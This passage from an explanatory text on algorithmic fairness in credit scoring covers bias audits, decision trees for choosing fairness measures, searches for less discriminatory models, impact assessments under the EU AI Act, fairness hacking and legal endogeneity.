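|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released better versions within about seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, made more errors than any of the three. The comparison suggests that being named prompted the improvements, but it does not prove it. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving as well, and the named companies knew what kind of test to expect. Amazon disputed the method when the results came out.

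In a second example, from American hospitals, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used program for choosing patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. The program predicted the cost of care, and less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on its own data. Together they tried a version that also predicted health, and the gap in chronic illness between Black and white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

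Such outcomes are not typical. Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed the field in *AI Auditing* (2024) and concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want. An outside auditor can publish a result but usually cannot force a company to respond, fix the product or compensate anyone.

The two successes are also a limited guide for lenders, because in both cases the firms gained from the correction. Software that recognises more faces is a better product, and a program that finds the sickest patients does its job better. Neither audit required a firm to give up predictive parity for equal error rates, or to accept more unpaid loans in order to refuse fewer creditworthy people.

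## How can a firm defend its choice before the law is settled?

Before it sees any results, a firm can choose a fairness measure and the largest gap between groups it will accept. It can then search for a model that works equally well with a smaller gap, and record the options it rejected. No procedure guarantees a favourable ruling, but a firm often has to prove that its system was justified, and evidence from the time of the decision is more convincing than reasons it gives after a complaint.

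US lenders have the longest experience of defending such choices, because federal examiners have regularly checked their compliance with fair lending law. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Everyone who worked for a lender covered by the law described a compliance unit, but one engineer doubted that any two institutions tested for bias in exactly the same way.

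### Who bears which error?

The lender from the earlier example, with groups A and B, refuses 300 creditworthy people, 200 of them in group B. Those refused go without a loan or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The lender also approves 150 people who default. It should write down both kinds of error and their effects before it picks a measure, because its accounts record the defaults but not the wrong refusals.

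A firm should also review the variables its model uses. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often sort variables into three lists: green for those with a clear link to credit, yellow for those that need more analysis and red for those the lender bans. After the Finnish decision on credit scores, a European lender would put repayment history on the green list and mother tongue on the red one. Part-time work, which counts against more women than men, belongs on the yellow list.

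### From errors to a measure

A decision tree leads from facts like these to a measure by asking questions in a fixed order. For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, it could look like this:

1. Does the law or the firm's own policy call for equal shares? If so, use demographic parity.
2. If not, can the firm trust its records of outcomes? If they reflect past discrimination, it should repair them or compare decision rates instead.
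3. If it can trust them, does a flag hurt or help the person? If it hurts, compare false positive rates. If it helps, compare false negative rates.
4. Does anyone use the score itself, for example to set an interest rate? If so, check as well that the same score means the same risk in every group.

The lender has no policy of equal shares, and its default records are fairly reliable, although it has to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Because a flag hurts the applicant, the lender uses the false positive rate as its main measure and predictive parity as a check.

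The lender could reach another measure by answering the second question differently, but the tree is still useful because an equality body can see exactly where it disagrees with the lender. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, also advise firms to choose the measure in advance and justify it, for instance with a theory of justice.

The lender must also check that it can lawfully achieve equality on its chosen measure. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, and that loans to men earned less than loans to women. Adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected the error but broken fair lending law.

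### Giving several measures some weight

A firm need not give one fairness measure absolute priority. Zehlike and colleagues note that lawyers usually balance conflicting rights by realising each in part, and their method, FAIM, applies a similar compromise to a finished model's scores. It calculates what each group's scores would be under each of Kleinberg's three conditions, then blends the versions using weights the firm chooses.

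Suppose an applicant from group B has a 40% risk score. Calibration would leave it at 40%, and the two balance conditions would lower it to 30% and 34% respectively. Weighting these three scores at 50%, 30% and 20% gives her a new score of 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 34 = 35.8%. If the lender refuses everyone above 37%, she gets the loan. But the lender might refuse an applicant from group A who also started at 40%, because the method adjusts each group's scores separately. A European court could treat this adjustment like a separate cut-off for each group.

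Zehlike and colleagues tested FAIM on artificial data, COMPAS scores and product rankings from the online shop Zalando, and consider it suitable for credit scoring. A cautious lender could use FAIM's weights without its adjustment. The lender would fix the weights in advance and use them to rank several models that each score everybody by the same formula.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

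A firm can probably defend its choice better by showing that it searched for less harmful alternatives than by arguing about fairness measures, because courts in both the EU and the US may ask whether such an alternative was available.

The search is worthwhile because many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose 30 of 50 men and 30 of 50 women are creditworthy. One model wrongly approves ten men and wrongly refuses ten women, so it approves 40 men and 20 women. Another wrongly approves five people and wrongly refuses five in each group, so it approves 30 men and 30 women. Both models make 20 errors across the 100 people.

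Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that US law should require firms to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. Their main example is Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, tried every subset of the model's input variables, and identified several models with smaller gaps. It considered these alternatives good enough because their performance was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own model. Upstart replied that the alternatives would reduce accuracy unacceptably and declined to follow the monitor's approach. The project had taken almost two years, and the two sides had never agreed how much worse an alternative could perform.

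The lender can avoid this dispute by setting the limit first. Suppose it earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €1,500 when one defaults, and its search produces two alternatives.

| Model | Creditworthy people refused in A | Creditworthy people refused in B | Gap | Correct refusals, A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 33.3% | 20.8 points | 60% and 60% | €325,000 |
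| Fewer variables | 13.0% | 28.3% | 15.3 points | 59% and 63% | €320,000 |
| Different model type | 13.8% | 20.8% | 7.1 points | 57% and 68% | €297,500 |

With a limit of 2% of profit, the lender would adopt the model with fewer variables, which costs 1.5% and wrongly refuses 30 fewer people in group B. It would reject the different model type, which costs 8.5% but wrongly refuses 75 fewer people in group B. A court might think a lender could afford €27,500 to avoid 75 wrong refusals.

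In the interviews with US lenders, such limits varied widely. Some lenders accept a loss of 1% to 2% in performance, and others accept none. One participant had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The lender could therefore base its limit on the deterioration it already tolerates before retraining, which would be hard to dismiss as arbitrary.

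The firm also needs to set a tolerance for the gap between the groups before it sees the table, because a 16-point tolerance chosen afterwards would prove nothing. The rule might accept gaps of up to five points and allow a larger one only if the search finds nothing better within the profit limit. A named manager would then have to sign the reasons and set a date for the next search.

### How long should the search last?

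The lender cannot train models forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. They assume that the firm trains the same kind of model repeatedly with random variations. Let t be the number of models so far, g the smallest gap in approval rates among them, and δ the risk of error the firm accepts. With probability of at least 1 − δ, one more model will on average reduce the gap by no more than:

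g × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

If the smallest gap is 20.8 points and δ is 5%, this limit is about 9 points after 10 models, 1.5 points after 101 and 0.2 points after 1,001. The lender can stop once the limit falls below a figure it set in advance, and can show the calculation to a court. When the lender measures the gap on limited data, the rule also needs an assumption about sampling error.

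In tests on credit, employment and mortgage data, the actual gains shrank much faster. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so a small lender would struggle to argue that training many models is too expensive, although larger datasets and more complex models would cost more.

The rule covers only one way of building the model, and a different set of variables might do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore suggests comparing different types of model as a low-effort first step, using mortgage lending as its example. The lender should also test the chosen model on fresh data, because when a model has the smallest gap among hundreds, that result is partly due to chance.

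Arguing that a better model is mathematically impossible would be a weak defence for the lender. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus a multiple of the share of bad borrowers it approves. With a multiple of one, the lender's original model scores 78.6 − 25 = 53.6 points. Someone with perfect foresight could approve 600 creditworthy people in each group and score 85.7, so a model with no gap in approval rates and at least the same usefulness as the lender's must exist. Such a model may be impossible to find in practice, so the lender would have a much better answer if it said that it had searched and not found one than if it claimed that none exists.

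Even a thorough search leaves some risk, because Laufer and colleagues show that a claimant can almost always construct a model that beats the firm's on past data, for example by memorising the data. They want courts to ask whether the claimant's model could reasonably be expected to do better on new applicants. If the question is whether the firm did something wrong, they think the court should use only data the firm had before launch. If the aim is to improve future decisions, later data are more accurate, but the firm could then lose because of something it couldn't have known. They leave this tension for the courts to resolve.

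### Evidence from assessments, consultation and contracts

US lenders usually write a memo for examiners that describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, and explains why they adopted or rejected any alternatives. The memo can also hurt the lender. Black, Koepke and colleagues note that a rejected model may prove that the lender knew of a better option. European firms should still keep such a record because they can bear the burden of proof.

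The fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 requires from lenders can help a firm defend its choice. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities, but any organisation can use it. It warns against treating the assessment as a checklist and says the assessment should inform the decision to use a system rather than justify that decision afterwards.

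ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module, sets out the guide's five phases. The lender would first decide who carries out the assessment and whom to consult, then identify the risks and remedies, decide whether to use the system, and monitor it. Consultation, the fifth phase, continues throughout the other four. In a strong assessment, the lender names the groups at risk, considers less intrusive options, including not using AI, and makes someone responsible for each remedy. An assessment is weak if the lender claims "minimal risk" without evidence or relies on the supplier's assurances.

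The Act only encourages consultation, in a recital, but the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) considers it essential. A debt advice charity or a migrant organisation might tell the lender that recent arrivals to the country have short repayment histories even when they have always paid their bills. The lender could then test whether rent payments improve its predictions for this group. A record of that test and its result would be much more useful evidence than a list of the organisations that came to a meeting.

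Unlike public authorities, banks do not have to publish a summary of the assessment, but ECNL advises campaign groups to use assessments in complaints and lawsuits.

A bank that buys its score needs much of the evidence from its supplier. The contract could require the supplier to report every agreed measure for each group, list the versions it rejected, and warn the bank before retraining the model. If the supplier tests on ethnic data, it should share only totals that identify nobody, because Article 4a forbids it to share the data themselves. A general promise to comply with the law is poor evidence because it does not record what anyone tested. The supplier can also agree to cover the bank's losses, but the bank would still be the defendant.

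After launch, the lender has to check that its reasons still hold. With 1,000 applicants from each group, chance alone will move the measured gap in approval rates by more than four points only about one time in twenty, so a five-point change is a sensible trigger for a new search. Where consumer credit rules allow it, the lender could also approve a random sample of people just below its cut-off to learn more about wrong refusals. If it approved 50 and 30% of them defaulted, the test would cost €5,000.

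### Fairness hacking

The main objection is that firms will choose whatever makes them look good. The lender has already chosen weights for its two measures, and these can determine which model looks best. With 70% on the gap in wrong refusals and 30% on the gap in correct refusals, the three models in the table have weighted gaps of 14.6, 12.0 and 8.3 points, so the different model type looks best. If the lender swaps the weights, the gaps become 6.2, 7.6 and 9.9 points, and the original model looks best.

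Meding and Hagendorff use the term "inter-metric fairness hacking" for searching for a convenient fairness measure. They trained a model on an American survey to predict how much health care people use, and compared Black and white patients on 12 measures. Four suggested bias against white patients and eight suggested bias against Black patients. A dishonest engineer could argue that the model was biased against either group by reporting only one measure.

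A firm can also keep the same fairness measure and change the groups or traits it compares, which Meding and Hagendorff call intra-metric fairness hacking. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of majority applicants, 30% of 900 applicants from several large minorities, and 50% of 100 applicants from a small minority. If the bank reports all minorities together, their refusal rate is 32%, two points above the majority's, and the small minority's 20-point gap is hidden.

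Critics can do the same in reverse. If someone tests a perfectly fair system on 20 unrelated traits, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one test will wrongly indicate bias. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. In the health data, the gap in equal opportunity (how often the model recognises people who do use a lot of care) was 12.1 points, with an uncorrected margin of error from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After a correction for all 134 traits in the data, the range included zero, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. A firm could therefore hide a real gap by adding irrelevant traits to its analysis.

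Meding and Hagendorff recommend reporting margins of error, fixing the list of groups in advance, and registering the whole plan with a neutral party before the analysis. The lender could deposit its plan with its auditors or with the authority that runs a regulatory sandbox. Registration stops the lender from changing the measure after seeing the results. It is less effective against a supplier on the tenth version of its product, because the supplier already knows which measure makes the product look good.

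They are less sure whether firms should report every measure, since the results will contradict each other. The lender can name one decisive measure, publish the others and explain why they are not decisive before a critic calculates them.

### When a firm's routine becomes the legal test

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied another way legal uncertainty can end. When a law is vague, firms set up procedures to show that they take it seriously, and judges gradually come to treat the procedures as compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this legal endogeneity in *When organizations rule*. They found that judges tend to treat the mere presence of measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. In a review of *Working Law*, Hetzler writes that Edelman sees employers' diversity programmes as "little more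 than cosmetic compliance".

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, commenting on Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), identifies three conditions that favour this process: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. The AI Act's bias duties meet all three, since consultants, auditors and standards committees will tell most firms what "appropriate measures" are.

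The interviews with US lenders suggest a similar pattern, with examiners in place of judges. Many lenders relied on removing one variable at a time and retraining the model, although several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models. They tested for race and sex but rarely for other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. One bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice. Such routines reduce the firm's uncertainty but undermine the law's aim, because the lender can satisfy its examiner without narrowing the gap.

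That certainty can also disappear. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its credit rules, so a memo that would have satisfied its examiners may now matter much less. But a lender that really searched for a better model can still use the results in court.

But routines are not always empty. The same system of examinations led every covered lender in the study to have a fair lending team and a few firms to compare thousands of models. A participant who knew the insurance industry, where nobody required such tests, had seen no regular testing there. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that managers do not always do harm when they turn legal duties into company procedures.

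The difference is largely what a firm must do with its findings. A lender whose policy is only to document alternatives can do so every year without ever approving more creditworthy people from group B. If the policy requires it to adopt any model that narrows the gap within the profit limit, applicants benefit even if judges accept the policy without looking closely. Courts and authorities could encourage the stronger policy by asking what changed after the last search.

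Edelman's evidence comes from American employment cases, and European decisions on automated systems have not followed that pattern so far. The Finnish tribunal examined the lender's variables, and the Dutch Institute examined the exam software's logs. Neither excused an organisation because it had a procedure. But these organisations could not offer the files the AI Act will require, so no European judge has yet had to decide how much weight to give a well-kept file.
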